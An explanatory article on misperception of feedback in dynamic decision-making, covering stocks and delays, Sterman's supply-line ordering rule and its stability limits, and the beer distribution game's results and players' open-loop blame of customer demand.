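# Misperception of feedback delays in dynamic decision-making experiments

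## Stocks, delays and the problem of late effects

Misperception of feedback is the error of managing something that responds late as if one's own past actions, and the delays in their effects, had not shaped the current situation. The term comes from John Sterman, a management researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who used it in the late 1980s to explain the results of his laboratory experiments. His subjects had to keep a simulated inventory, or the capacity of a simulated industry, close to a target. Most of them made it swing far above and below the target, although demand changed only once, early on.

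The subject falls between control engineering and the psychology of judgment. It requires only a few technical terms, most of which have examples in a bathroom.

### A bath and a slow shower

A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates over time, such as the water in a bathtub or the goods in a warehouse. It changes only through its *inflow* (for the bath, the faucet) and its *outflow* (the drain). The level rises when inflow exceeds outflow and falls when the reverse is true. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst, uses the bathtub to show why stocks change slowly. Someone can open a faucet in a second, but the tub still takes time to fill. She also counts nonmaterial things as stocks, such as the public's trust in officials, which corruption lowers and the experience of a well-functioning government raises.

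A person running a bath watches the water and shuts the faucet when it reaches the level they want. This is *negative feedback*, in which a gap between the actual and desired states leads to an action that shrinks the gap. ("Negative" means only that the correction runs against the deviation.) The classic example is a thermostat. In an earlier version of her essay, Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), Meadows says any such loop needs a goal, a device that detects departures from the goal, and a means of response, such as a furnace.

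None of this is hard as long as the bather can see the water rise. It becomes harder when there is a *delay*, the time between an action and its effect, or between an effect and someone noticing it. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so the water went from hot to cold and back to hot.

The sluggish shower is one of the first models that newcomers to this field meet, and *To Shower or Not to Shower* (Morecroft, Larsen and colleagues, 1994) gives equations for it. Cold water at 10 °C flows at a fixed rate, and the tap mixes in up to twice as much water at 70 °C. The bather wants 25 °C, which requires a tap setting one sixth of the way from cold to hot. Suppose the tap stands at one tenth, which gives 20 °C. For each degree below the target, the simulated bather aims to turn the tap through a tenth of the remaining scale,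 so a five-degree gap calls for a turn through half of it, spread over about six seconds. At that speed the tap passes the correct setting in about one second, but the warmer water takes about four seconds to reach the shower head. Until it arrives, the bather still feels cold and keeps turning the tap.

Most people eventually get a single shower under control. Morecroft and colleagues attribute this to the direct, though delayed, link between turning the tap and feeling the result. They then let two showers draw on the same limited supply of hot water. Each bather's temperature now depends partly on what the other is doing behind the wall, and it is quite possible that neither ever finds a comfortable setting.

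### Late effects and late news

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) separates the lag between an action and its effect on the stock from the lag between a change in the stock and the manager's perception of it. The first lag is a late effect, as when an electricity company orders a new power plant and must wait several years before the plant can generate anything. The second is late news, when the effect has already happened but the manager does not yet know. Meadows points out that either lag can make people overshoot and undershoot their goal.

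The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer spent years studying such lags with a simulated forest fire, which a fire chief fights from a command post. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay. *Dead time* runs from the chief's order until the crews start to respond. The *time constant* is the time the order needs to take effect, while the crews travel and bring the fire under control. If the crews are slow to report, this adds an *information delay*. At the command post, the chief experiences all three as a single wait between giving an order and learning its result.

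Slow crews and slow reports call for different remedies, as Brehmer explained in his paper for Collyer (1992), *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*. When crews are slow to act, the chief has to decide before the need is visible. The fire spreads while they travel, so he has to send enough crews for the larger fire they will find on arrival. When reports are slow, he has to estimate when the crews have finished and can go elsewhere.

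People in Brehmer's simulation seemed able to compensate for travel times, which they could watch on the screen. They did not compensate for dead time or late reports, even when the experimenters told them about these delays. Even the success with travel times may not show that people understood the delay. In the later experiment by Brehmer and Elg, participants did not learn the time constants. They tended to send more crews than the fire required, which is a decent policy for fires whether or not one understands the delay.

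### Dinners on the way

Delays matter so much because of what accumulates during them. Sterman explains this with the examples of a hammer and a restaurant. To drive a nail into a board, one can check whether the head sticks out, hit it if it does, and repeat until it is flush. This simple rule works because each blow shows its full effect at once and the nail does not come back out on its own.

A hungry diner applies the same rule. He is hungry, so he orders dinner. Each time the waiter passes before the food arrives, the diner is still hungry and orders another dinner. When the first plate arrives, the others are still on their way. He measured his hunger correctly every time, but he left out the *supply line*, which is everything already ordered or set in motion that has not yet arrived or taken effect.

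A sensible supply line can be large. Sterman describes a retailer who wants to receive 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier who takes six weeks to deliver. To maintain that rate, the retailer must have 6,000 widgets on order at any time, and if delivery slows to twelve weeks, the figure doubles. None of these widgets is on the shelf, so a manager who looks only at the stock there will overlook them.

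Sterman expects readers to object that nobody really orders five dinners, so he adds the example of a cook who switches off an electric range and still burns the food, because the coils hold a supply line of heat that keeps warming the pot. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) gives another everyday example, a teenager who drinks too much because the last few glasses have not yet taken effect. Most people learn to allow for this delay because the consequences arrive within hours, have a fairly obvious cause and are hard to forget. Managers get no such lesson from an investment that takes years to complete, though their successors may.

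These examples are illustrations and don't prove how managers behave. Sterman treats whether people attend to the supply line as an empirical question to be settled case by case. People can sometimes safely ignore it, as with the nail, and sometimes can't see it, as in a market where each firm doesn't know what its competitors have on order.

### Decisions that change the next decision

The fire chief's job is what psychologists call a *dynamic decision task*, which Brehmer defines by four features. The task requires a series of decisions. These depend on one another, since a crew sent north is not available in the south. The situation changes both by itself and because of what the decision maker does, which makes it hard to judge how much of a change is one's own doing. Brehmer gives the example of a government and its opposition assigning credit and blame for government policy. Finally,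 the decisions must be made in real time, when the fire requires them, whether or not the chief feels ready. Much of the research relaxes this last requirement. Sterman's subjects, for example, made their decisions in turns, and in his investment experiment they could take as long as they liked.

A choice between two lotteries involves no stocks or delayed effects. The experimenter can reveal the result immediately, and the subject's choice does not affect the next pair of lotteries. The psychologist Ward Edwards distinguished such static decisions from dynamic ones in 1962. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, quote his view that the theory of dynamic decisions is "so difficult and so much fun" because the environment may change while one is still collecting information about it.

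In research on judgment, "feedback" often means *outcome feedback*, or learning how a decision turned out. Sterman uses the word more broadly, to mean the changes that a person's past actions cause in the conditions of the next choice. For example, a firm that raises production may push down the price of its goods, make labor and materials scarcer, and provoke its competitors. It then faces these changes when it next decides how much to produce.

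Tasks of this kind are common in hospitals and factories as well as in forests, yet psychologists were slow to study them. Brehmer gives two reasons. Decision researchers usually compared what people chose with the best possible choice, which often cannot be calculated for a dynamic task. A dynamic task also has to react to the subject, which pencil and paper cannot do, so such experiments became practical only when laboratories had computers. In 1981 the psychologist Robin Hogarth complained that his colleagues had concentrated on discrete incidents and paid too little attention to feedback between people and their surroundings. Deng, Kellen and Hotaling (2026), in *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, still find that most research on risky choice deals with simple static scenarios.

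### Where the research came from

The engineering side of the field begins with Jay Forrester, who built feedback controls for radar antennas and gun mounts at MIT during the Second World War and moved to its new management school in 1956. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls a chance conversation with people from General Electric, who were puzzled by their household appliance plants. At times the plants worked around the clock, yet within a few years they were dismissing every second worker. The easy explanation, business cycles, was not entirely convincing.

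Forrester asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions. Then he drew columns on a notebook page for inventories, employees and orders, and worked out week by week what those decisions would lead to. He found that the company's ordinary policies could make employment swing even if customers' orders never changed.

His book *Industrial Dynamics* followed in 1961. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls it the founding work of the field, which took a more general name later in the 1960s and is now known as system dynamics. The field's central claim is still close to the one on the notebook page. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, a 2026 article, attributes much of a system's behavior to its internal structure, including its stocks, flows and delays, rather than mainly to outside shocks.

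Psychologists came to similar problems by other routes. Diehl's *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989) traces the theory of dynamic decisions to papers that Edwards and Toda published in 1962. In Germany, Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began studying *komplexes Problemlösen* (complex problem solving) in the mid-1970s. Their best-known simulation, Lohhausen, uses more than 2,000 variables to model a small town. The subject runs the town for ten simulated years as a mayor with dictatorial powers and a vague instruction to look after the inhabitants' welfare.

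Dörner noticed habits typical of people who did badly in such simulations. Some jumped from one goal to the next, some clung to a single goal they felt able to reach, and some blamed others or the simulation. He saw these habits more as a result of failure than as a cause, though they then made matters worse.

### What the claim is

Sterman combined the two lines of work. He took simulation models of the kind Forrester had developed and had a person make the decisions instead of a formula.

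Misperception of feedback has two parts. First, people react too strongly to the gap between the stock they have and the stock they want, and they give too little weight to the supply line, which is what they have ordered but not yet received. Second, they treat their surroundings as given when their own decisions are changing them. People who do this tend to give an *open-loop explanation*, which places the cause of events outside the system and leaves out the effects of their own decisions. Most players of the beer distribution game, a board game about a supply chain, blamed their troubles on customer demand, which had hardly changed. A person can make one of these errors without the other. For example, a player might know that his orders are causing the swings and still lose track of the supply line.

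Brehmer and Elg, however, remind system dynamicists that people have coped with at least some dynamic systems for centuries without formally understanding delays. They use rules of thumb, some of which are rather good. Many American cities, for instance, place their fire stations so that a crew can reach any burning house within a fixed number of minutes, without anyone having to calculate how fires grow. A laboratory task that takes such aids away might make people look more helpless than they are. People who order "too much" in a group experiment may also have reasons for doing so, such as doubts about what their partners will do.

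The remaining question is whether people do handle delays badly and, if so, why. The answer matters to anyone whose decisions take effect slowly, which may include people who train AI models. They may be in the diner's position, because they choose data and rewards now but may see the effects on a deployed model's behavior only months later, after making several more decisions.

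## Why ignoring orders in transit causes oscillation

To find out whether people neglect the supply line, Sterman needed a description of ordering in which the neglect would show up as a number. He proposed this rule for the quantity a manager orders each week:

orders = max(0, expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × supply line))

The rule also explains why a stock oscillates when people ignore the supply line, and how slow or strong a correction must be for that to happen.

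### The ordering rule

Sterman starts from three reasons for ordering. A manager has to replace what she expects customers to take, close any gap between the stock she has and the stock she wants, and keep enough on order. If her stock is on target and her forecasts are accurate, ordering only the expected demand will hold it there. But each forecasting error would move the stock a little off target, and nothing would bring it back.

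The *adjustment fraction*, α, is the share of the gap that she tries to close in each period. With α = 0.1, for example, she orders a tenth of the missing amount. The *supply-line weight*, β, is the share of the supply line that she takes into account. With β = 1 she counts a unit on order as much as a unit on the shelf, while with β = 0 she ignores orders until they arrive. S′ is the desired stock plus β times the desired supply line. The "max" means that her orders cannot be negative.

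Sterman gave the stock and the supply line separate adjustment fractions, and β is the supply line's fraction divided by the stock's. He expected β to lie between 0 and 1, since the supply line is less noticeable than the stock and costs the manager nothing directly.

The psychology behind the rule is *anchoring and adjustment*, a habit of judgment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. Someone estimating an unknown quantity starts from a number they know (the anchor) and adjusts it for other things. Here the anchor is expected demand, which the manager can judge from the orders she receives. Sterman claims only that people tend to order more than demand when stock is low, and to order less when they notice that the supply line is full. He does not suppose that anyone works out the formula.

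Economists had used versions of this rule since the 1930s, but Sterman points out that they had assumed it or justified it under special conditions, without testing it experimentally. Control engineers build it into real systems. *Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"* (Warburton, Disney and colleagues, 2004) mentions a company that uses a rule of this kind to control the flow of more than 6,000 products. The rule is reasonable in itself, but whether it works depends on α and β.

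### An example, week by week

Suppose customers take 10 units every week and the manager knows it. An order arrives four weeks after she places it. Her stock is 8 units below target, the supply line holds its usual amount, and α is 0.5. In the table, the gap is her stock minus the target, and the extra order is what she orders on top of the usual 10.

| Week | Gap, β = 0 | Extra order, β = 0 | Gap, β = 1 | Extra order, β = 1 |
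|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | +4 | −8 | +4 |
| 1 | −8 | +4 | −8 | +2 |
| 2 | −8 | +4 | −8 | +1 |
| 3 | −8 | +4 | −8 | +0.5 |
| 4 | −4 | +2 | −4 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +0.13 |
| 6 | +4 | −2 | −1 | +0.06 |
| 7 | +8 | −4 | −0.5 | +0.03 |
| 8 | +10 | −5 | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| 9 | +10 | −5 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| 10 | +8 | −4 | −0.06 | about 0 |
| 11 | +4 | −2 | −0.03 | about 0 |
| 12 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.02 | about 0 |
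| 13 | −6 | +3 | −0.01 | about 0 |
| 14 | −10 | +5 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 15 | −12 | +6 | about 0 | about 0 |

With β = 0 she sees a shortfall of 8 and orders 4 extra. A week later these haven't arrived, so she orders another 4, and by the time the first delivery arrives she has ordered 16 extra units to cover a shortfall of 8. In week 5 the stock is on target, so she orders the usual 10, although 10 surplus units are still on their way.

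Then she makes the same mistake in reverse. From week 6 to week 11 she cuts her orders by a total of 22 units to remove a surplus that never exceeds 10, which leaves her 12 short in week 15. The swings keep growing, to a surplus of 14.25 units in week 22 and a shortfall of 16.75 in week 29, even though customers buy exactly 10 units a week throughout.

With β = 1 she also first orders 4 extra. The next week the shelf is still 8 short, but 4 of the missing units are on order, so she orders half of the other 4. Her extra orders total 8, and the stock never overshoots.

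If she raised α to 1 as well, she would order all 8 units in week 0 and nothing extra afterwards. The gap would close in week 4, the earliest any order could close it.

The same values, α = 1 and β = 1, worked best in Sterman's simulations of the beer distribution game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next. The game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the best possible play, so he had a computer play all four positions by his rule and searched for the values that gave the lowest total cost. According to Sterman, counting the whole supply line prevents overordering, which lets a manager correct quickly without destabilizing the system.

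In the best setting, the simulated managers also never revised their forecast of demand. With these values, the target for stock and supply line combined stays fixed, so each manager orders exactly what has gone out since the last order. Croson, Donohue and colleagues likewise note in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* that when demand is constant and everyone knows it, costs are lowest if each manager passes on the order received.

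Sterman obtained this result under two conditions. He gave all four positions the same α and β to make the search manageable, and the game charges players for stock and unfilled orders but not for changing how much they order from week to week.

### How strong a correction can be

The growing swings in the example depend on the size of α. With β = 0 and steady demand, the gap x obeys a short equation:

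x(t+1) = x(t) − αx(t−k)

Next week's gap is this week's gap plus the correction the manager chose k weeks ago, based on the gap she saw then. Here k is the delay in weeks minus one, so a four-week delay gives k = 3.

At the limit of stability, a regular swing continues forever at the same size. If such a swing advances by an angle ω each week, the equation requires α = 2 sin(ω/2), and the timing of the correction requires ω = π/(2k+1) for the slowest swing, which is the first to get out of hand as α rises. Together these give the largest α that the system can tolerate. The gap dies away from any starting point if, and only if,

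0 < α < 2cos(kπ/(2k+1))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, states this condition and proves a more general version for two linked quantities. He credits the original condition to Levin and May (1976), published in a population biology journal, and to Kuruklis (1994).

| Delay (weeks) | k | Swings grow if α is above | Length of a swing at that limit (weeks) | No overshoot if α is at most |
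|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 2 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 6 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.445 | 14 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.347 | 18 | 0.082 |

The manager in the example used α = 0.5 with a four-week delay, which is above the limit of 0.445. Her surpluses peak 14 weeks apart, which matches the prediction in the table. One of Sterman's players, who ran a factory with a three-week delay, also exceeded the limit for that delay. His estimated values were α = 0.65 and β = 0.

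The last column of the table follows from the threshold k^k/(k+1)^(k+1) in *Oscillations of First Order Linear Delay Difference Equations* (2006). This threshold is much lower than the limit above which swings grow. With a four-week delay, a manager who ignores the supply line can correct only about a tenth of the gap per week without any overshoot.

The case of β = 1 is simpler. One can add the stock and the supply line together and follow the total. A delivery only moves units from the supply line to the shelf, so it leaves the total unchanged, and the delay drops out of the problem. If y is the gap in this total, then

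y(t+1) = (1 − α)y(t)

The gap shrinks to zero for any α between 0 and 2, however long the delay, and does not overshoot if α is at most 1. Disney, Towill and van de Velde (2004), in *Variance amplification and the golden ratio in production and inventory control*, find the same limits for the engineers' version of the rule.

Most real managers presumably fall somewhere in between. For a partial weight, the extra order e follows

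e(t+1) = (1 − αβ)e(t) − α(1 − β)e(t−k)

*Stability of a delay difference system* (2006) quotes a classical result that an equation of this form is stable at any delay if the absolute values of its two coefficients add up to less than 1. For α up to 1, this holds whenever β is above one half. A manager can therefore overlook a good part of the supply line and still avoid growing swings, although she may get swings that die out.

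Warburton and colleagues reach a similar answer for a manager who adjusts her orders continuously. If she ignores the supply line, α times the delay has to stay below π/2, or about 1.57. In their formula, this limit rises to about 2.7 if she counts a quarter of the supply line, and there is no limit if she counts half or more. They wrote the paper to correct a stability formula that Riddalls and Bennett published in 2002, which was right for β = 0 but too pessimistic for the partial weights they checked.

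In *The Stability of Supply Chains*, Riddalls and Bennett (2000) relate the beer game to a *Smith predictor*, a controller that uses a built-in model of the delay to allow for commands that have not yet taken effect. A person with a low β is like a Smith predictor with a poor model.

### Counting the supply line or correcting more gently

A person can thus avoid the swings either by counting the supply line or by leaving it out and making smaller corrections. If she leaves it out, whether the swings occur depends roughly on α times the delay, so if deliveries take twice as long, she has to correct about half as strongly.

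Smaller corrections slow the recovery. If the manager in the example ignores the supply line but lowers α to 0.1, her stock no longer overshoots. However, it is still 4 units short in week 8 and comes within one unit of the target only in week 16. If she counts what is on order, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, it gets that close in week 6. The total shortfall over all weeks is 80 unit-weeks in the first case and 40 in the second. The minimum possible is 32, reached with α = 1 and β = 1, because nothing extra can arrive in the first four weeks.

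When the supply line is ignored, allowing a small overshoot keeps the stock closer to its target overall than allowing none. Mutallip and Yasarcan, in *A Parametric Analysis of the Effect of a Material Supply Line Delay*, raised the target of a simulated stock by one unit and added up how far the stock was from the target over a long run. With β = 0 and a fixed delay, the stock began to swing once α times the delay reached 0.38, and the swings grew over time once it passed 1.56. The total deviation was smallest at 0.59, well inside the range where the stock swings a little. They call this surprising because much of the literature tries to eliminate every oscillation. For a four-week delay, 0.59 means an α of about 0.15. In the example, this gives an overshoot of less than half a unit and a total deviation of about 60 unit-weeks, which is better than 80 but still clearly worse than 40.

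Gentle correction can make sense even for someone who counts the whole supply line, if changing orders is expensive. A factory that makes 5 units one week and 15 the next has to pay for idle workers and then for overtime. Disney and colleagues considered random demand and weighted the variance of orders and the variance of stock equally. The best α was about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, whatever the delay. In their example with a production delay of one period, this setting cuts the variance of orders by 55 percent compared with α = 1 and raises that of stock by less than 9 percent. *On the bullwhip and inventory variance produced by an ordering policy* also reports that calmer orders come with a slower recovery of stock. Sterman's α = 1 is therefore best for a game in which changing orders costs nothing, and a lower value might well suit a real factory better.

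An ordering policy that counts the supply line needs an estimate of the delivery time, as Disney and Towill (2005) point out in *Eliminating inventory drift in supply chains*. In *Stability analysis of a constrained inventory system*, Wang and Disney (2011) examined what happens when the estimate is wrong and the manager calculates her supply line by adding up the recent orders she believes are still outstanding. With α = 1 and β = 1, her stock settles if she has the delay right. If deliveries take one period and she assumes two, it fluctuates irregularly and never settles. If they take two and she assumes one, it repeats the same swing indefinitely. A manager who keeps a list of undelivered orders would not have this particular problem.

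### What the simple model leaves out

The equations for x and y allow negative orders, as if the manager could send surplus goods back at no cost. In the example with β = 0, the rule would first produce a negative order in week 48. Sterman's "max" prevents negative orders. Firms sometimes cancel orders, and he mentions the American nuclear power industry of the 1970s, where cancellations could exceed new orders. He would model cancellations separately because they have their own costs and procedures.

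Wang and Disney analyzed the effect of banning negative orders for delays of one and two periods. The ban does not change which combinations of α and β let the stock settle. With other combinations, it limits the size of many swings that would otherwise grow forever, but the stock still never settles. Some of these swings repeat regularly and others are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course later.

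The model also assumes that the delay is fixed. In the beer game, as Croson and colleagues explain, a retailer waits four weeks if the wholesaler has the beer in stock and longer if it doesn't. A manager with β = 0 and α = 0.4 is just within the limit at four weeks and beyond it at five. Her own large orders may empty the supplier's warehouse, so the delay tends to lengthen when she is already ordering too much.

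A fixed delay is the harshest case in another respect. If an order arrives over several weeks instead of all at once, a manager who ignores the supply line sees some of its effect early. Mutallip and Yasarcan found that the swings then grow only when she corrects more strongly. In the most spread-out case they tried, where a constant fraction of the supply line arrives each period, the swings never grew.

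Finally, the model has only one manager. *Analyzing the effect of the inventory policy on order and inventory variability* extends the analysis to two linked stages and proves that ordering based only on visible stock is unstable in practical settings, while policies that count goods on order are stable. This supports the lesson of the simple model, as long as all stages follow the same policy.

Counting every order in transit is less certain to help a single manager whose partners undercount theirs. In *Results of a Beer Game Experiment*, Edali and Yasarcan simulated the beer game for 520 weeks with three positions using the average values that Sterman had estimated from his subjects (α = 0.26, β = 0.34) and the fourth using α = 1 and β = 1. When the fourth was the wholesaler, the team's total cost was $34,684.50. The best wholesaler values they found for these partners, α = 0.09 and β =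 0.07, reduced it to $7,320. This wholesaler ignores nearly the whole supply line but does little harm because it corrects very gently. For the distributor and the factory, too, α = β = 1 cost the team more than four times as much as the best values, although those were much closer to 1 than the wholesaler's. Only for the retailer did α = β = 1 do little harm, with a team cost of $4,715 against $4,549 for the best values.

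## The beer distribution game and what its players blamed

The values α = 0.26 and β = 0.34 in that simulation are averages for people who played the beer distribution game in the 1980s. In a 1989 study in *Management Science*, Sterman used the players' orders to estimate how much weight they gave to the supply line. He also asked them after the game what they thought had gone wrong.

### How to run the game

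Four people form a team and sit along a board as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, in that order. Pennies or plastic chips stand for cases of beer, and players write their orders on slips of paper. A face-down deck of cards holds the customers' orders, one card per week.

Each player starts with 12 cases in stock. Each pair of neighbors has two boxes between them for beer in transit, with four cases in each, and two places for order slips, which all read 4. As long as customers buy four cases a week and everyone orders four, nothing changes.

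Martinez-Moyano (2024), in *History of the Beer Game*, lists seven steps for each week, which come down to these five:

1. Take the beer from the nearest box into stock, and move the beer behind it one box closer.
2. Read the incoming order and ship it, along with any backlog, as far as the stock allows. The retailer turns over a customer card instead of reading a slip.
3. Write down the stock, or the backlog of unfilled orders.
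4. Move the order slips one place toward the supplier. The factory brews what it requested the week before.
5. Decide how much to order, and lay the new slip face down.

Only the last step involves a decision. If the retailer orders at the end of week 10, the wholesaler reads the slip in week 12 and ships the beer, which arrives at the start of week 14. The retailer therefore waits four weeks, or longer if the wholesaler has run out. The factory always waits three weeks because it has unlimited capacity and raw materials.

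A case in stock costs $0.50 per week and a case of backlog costs $1.00. The team's score is the total for all four positions. Every player puts $1 into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total takes all of it.

Players may not talk to each other about the game. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the others see just the order slips from their neighbor. However, players can see one another's chips on the board, and Sterman concedes that their outbursts may also reveal information.

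In the opening weeks everyone orders four cases to learn the routine. In week 5 the customers' order rises without announcement from four cases to eight and stays there. The leader tells the players to expect 50 weeks but stops after about 36, so that they don't adjust their orders to the approaching end. The surprise works only once, so iSixSigma, a trade website, advises organizers to choose people who have never played or who promise not to reveal the trick.

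The game is much simpler than a real supply chain. Sterman (2015) points out in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that it has no strikes, machine breakdowns or shortages of money. It also lacks the usual commercial reasons for uneven orders, such as quantity discounts, changing prices, and customers competing for scarce goods.

### Eleven teams

Over four years, Sterman collected records of 48 games with 192 players. The players kept these records by hand and often made mistakes. Sterman checked the records with a computer model and discarded every game with errors of more than a few cases per week for more than a few weeks. This left 11 games with 44 players, including students at MIT's management school, executives from various firms and senior executives of a computer company.

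| Average of 11 teams | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

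The retailer's stock ran down first, then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. As their stocks fell, the players ordered more. Backlogs were largest between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, stocks rose far above the initial 12 cases, and orders collapsed. Sterman gives the average period of the swing as 21 weeks. This is evidently the time a stock took to return to its starting level, so it covers the shortage but not the surplus that followed.

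The swings also grew from the customer's end of the supply chain to the producer's end, a pattern known as the *bullwhip effect*. Customers raised their weekly order by 4 cases, while the factory's orders rose by 28 on average, seven times as much.

Some of the growth in orders is unavoidable. Suppose a retailer orders eight cases a week as soon as customers do. For the next four weeks she still receives four cases a week and sells eight, so her stock falls by 16 cases. To rebuild it, she has to order more than eight a week for a while, so her supplier faces a larger jump in orders than she did. Sterman shows the same effect with a simulated manufacturer that fully accounts for its supply line. When its customers order 20 percent more, it briefly raises production starts by 42 percent, then settles down without oscillating. A peak in orders above eight cases is therefore not necessarily a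 mistake in the beer game. The large surplus afterwards is harder to excuse, since customers never bought less than before.

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204, which is the cost of the best simulated game (α = β = 1). A lower cost may be possible, so Sterman calls the benchmark an upper bound on the minimum cost.

The comparison is a little unfair to the players, though. The simulated managers had no more information than the players did, but Sterman found their best settings by testing them on this particular pattern of demand. A player who feared further jumps in demand would have had reason to keep more beer in stock. Holding 12 cases for 36 weeks costs $216 per position, or $864 per team. The average team's costs were more than twice that, so caution alone does not explain them.

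### Fitting the rule to the orders

The ordering rule has four unknown numbers for each player: α, β, the target S′, and the speed at which expected demand follows incoming orders. A computer tried many combinations and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between the player's predicted and actual orders.

The rule fitted well. R², here the squared correlation between predicted and actual orders, averaged 0.71 and fell below 0.5 for only six of the 44 players. The mean β was 0.34, so the typical player took about a third of the supply line into account. This mean excludes four players whose β is meaningless because they did not respond to their stock at all (α = 0). Only five players counted more than two thirds of the supply line, and nine had an estimated β of exactly zero. The individual estimates are rough, and for 15 players β was not statistically different from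 zero.

Sterman also used the estimates to infer the players' targets. Their desired stock was about 14 cases, close to the 12 they started with, which suggests that they anchored on the starting level. Their desired supply line was only 8.4 cases. With a four-week delay, even the original demand of four cases a week requires 16 on order, so they seem to have underestimated the delay. This evidence is weaker than the estimates of β, because the underlying calculation explains only 9 percent of the differences between players' targets.

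Sterman then simulated the games with the fitted rules in place of the players. The rules predicted costs less well than orders, with an R² of 0.40 for costs. Simulated costs were only about 5 percent lower than the players' costs. The reduction came mainly from removing the erratic week-to-week variation in orders. Most of the excess cost therefore came from the players' regular way of ordering, and little from random slips.

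Many players dislike this conclusion. They argue that they considered all sorts of information and that three cues (incoming orders, stock and supply line) cannot capture their reasoning. Sterman responds with graphs of five games and invites readers to find the one that is a simulation, which uses the average values and a little random noise.

The average values are not extreme. With α = 0.26 and a fixed four-week delay, a single manager's swings would die out even if she ignored the supply line completely, since they grow only when α exceeds 0.445. Swings die out less easily in the game because the delay varies and four such managers are linked, each passing a larger swing to the next.

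### The Grizzly and Suds factories

The factory player on the Grizzly team, with α = 0.65 and β = 0, shows what β means in practice. Around week 15 the team's distributor began raising its orders from 4 cases a week to 20, and the factory fell into backlog. The player ordered about two thirds of the shortfall three weeks in a row before any of the beer arrived. His orders peaked at 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19.

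When the beer arrived, the factory's stock climbed to 69 cases just as the distributor, who had also overordered, cut back to about five cases a week. The player finished with more beer than he could sell. His orders had risen by 46 cases in response to an increase of 16.

The Suds team's factory had a more difficult distributor, whose orders reached 50 cases in week 20. The factory player had α = 0.35 and β = 1.05, so he accounted for the whole supply line. His orders began to fall before his backlog peaked, because enough beer was already on the way. They rose only 85 percent as much as the distributor's, so he damped the swing in orders.

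The players differed in α as well as β, and each dealt with a different distributor, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it shows that a player in the same position, with the same delay, could avoid making the swing worse.

### What the players blamed

According to Sterman, emotions ran high after the games. Most players were frustrated that they could not control the system, and many felt at the mercy of outside forces. He asked the players to draw the customers' orders over the course of the game, though only the retailers had seen those orders.

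Most players drew customer demand as a wave. In a typical drawing, demand rose from 4 cases a week to a peak somewhere between 12 and 40, then dropped to between 0 and 12. Players running the factories and distributors drew the largest waves, and those running the wholesalers drew smaller ones. Most players thought customers had asked for more beer and then stopped buying just as it arrived. Only a small fraction thought demand had been more or less constant.

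When Sterman revealed the actual customer orders, many players were shocked and some refused to believe him. Most had given open-loop explanations, which attribute the swings to outside events. Few had suggested that their own decisions caused the swings, and fewer still had mentioned the delays or the beer in transit.

The exercise is still part of the game. Harvard Business Publishing sells a root beer version with graphs that let teachers compare the demand students perceived with the actual demand. The System Dynamics Society's discussion guide, which Martinez-Moyano reproduces, tells leaders to explain why people assume the customer is at fault.

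Players blame each other too. Allen (2015), in *Voted Off The Island At Berkeley Haas*, quotes Sterman on the benefits of playing in the same room, where teammates can look each other in the eye and say, "You're the problem." At a debriefing held by the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics (2017), a factory player complained of "mixed signals" from the distributor. Teammates are at least part of the supply chain, but blaming them still leaves out the player's own orders.

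The players' diagnosis affected the remedies they proposed. When Sterman asked how they could do better, many suggested better forecasts of customer demand. This makes sense if customers caused the wave, since a firm that sees a wave coming can prepare for it. Even a retailer who admitted a mistake at the 2017 debriefing described it as forecasting too low and then too high.

Sterman agrees that better forecasts would probably help, but he thinks the main problem is the ordering policy. In the week-by-week example above, the manager with β = 0 knew demand perfectly and still produced growing swings. Croson and Donohue (2006) later found in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* that swings still grow along the chain when everyone knows the distribution of demand.

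Players can also save money by making better use of what they already know. Thompson and Badizadegan (2015), in *Valuing Information In Complex Systems*, reach lower expected costs than earlier studies of the game and argue that performance can sometimes improve substantially without new information.

Sterman suspects that open-loop explanations also make learning harder. A player who thinks customers caused the trouble has no reason to change how he orders. He may study his customers more carefully next time and then overorder again.

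### Was it reasonable to blame demand?

The players farther up the chain had some grounds for their belief. The Grizzly factory received orders that rose from 4 cases to 20 and then fell to about 5. The player there could not see the customers' cards, so if he assumed that the distributor was passing on what customers wanted, he would naturally draw a wave. The players who received the largest swings also drew the largest waves, which fits this explanation. They overlooked that they and their partners had enlarged the swings.

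Asking players to draw the pattern of demand may also have led them to think there was one. Sterman shows typical drawings but does not count them, and he does not report separately what the retailers blamed. "Most" and "few" are therefore his impressions from many sessions.

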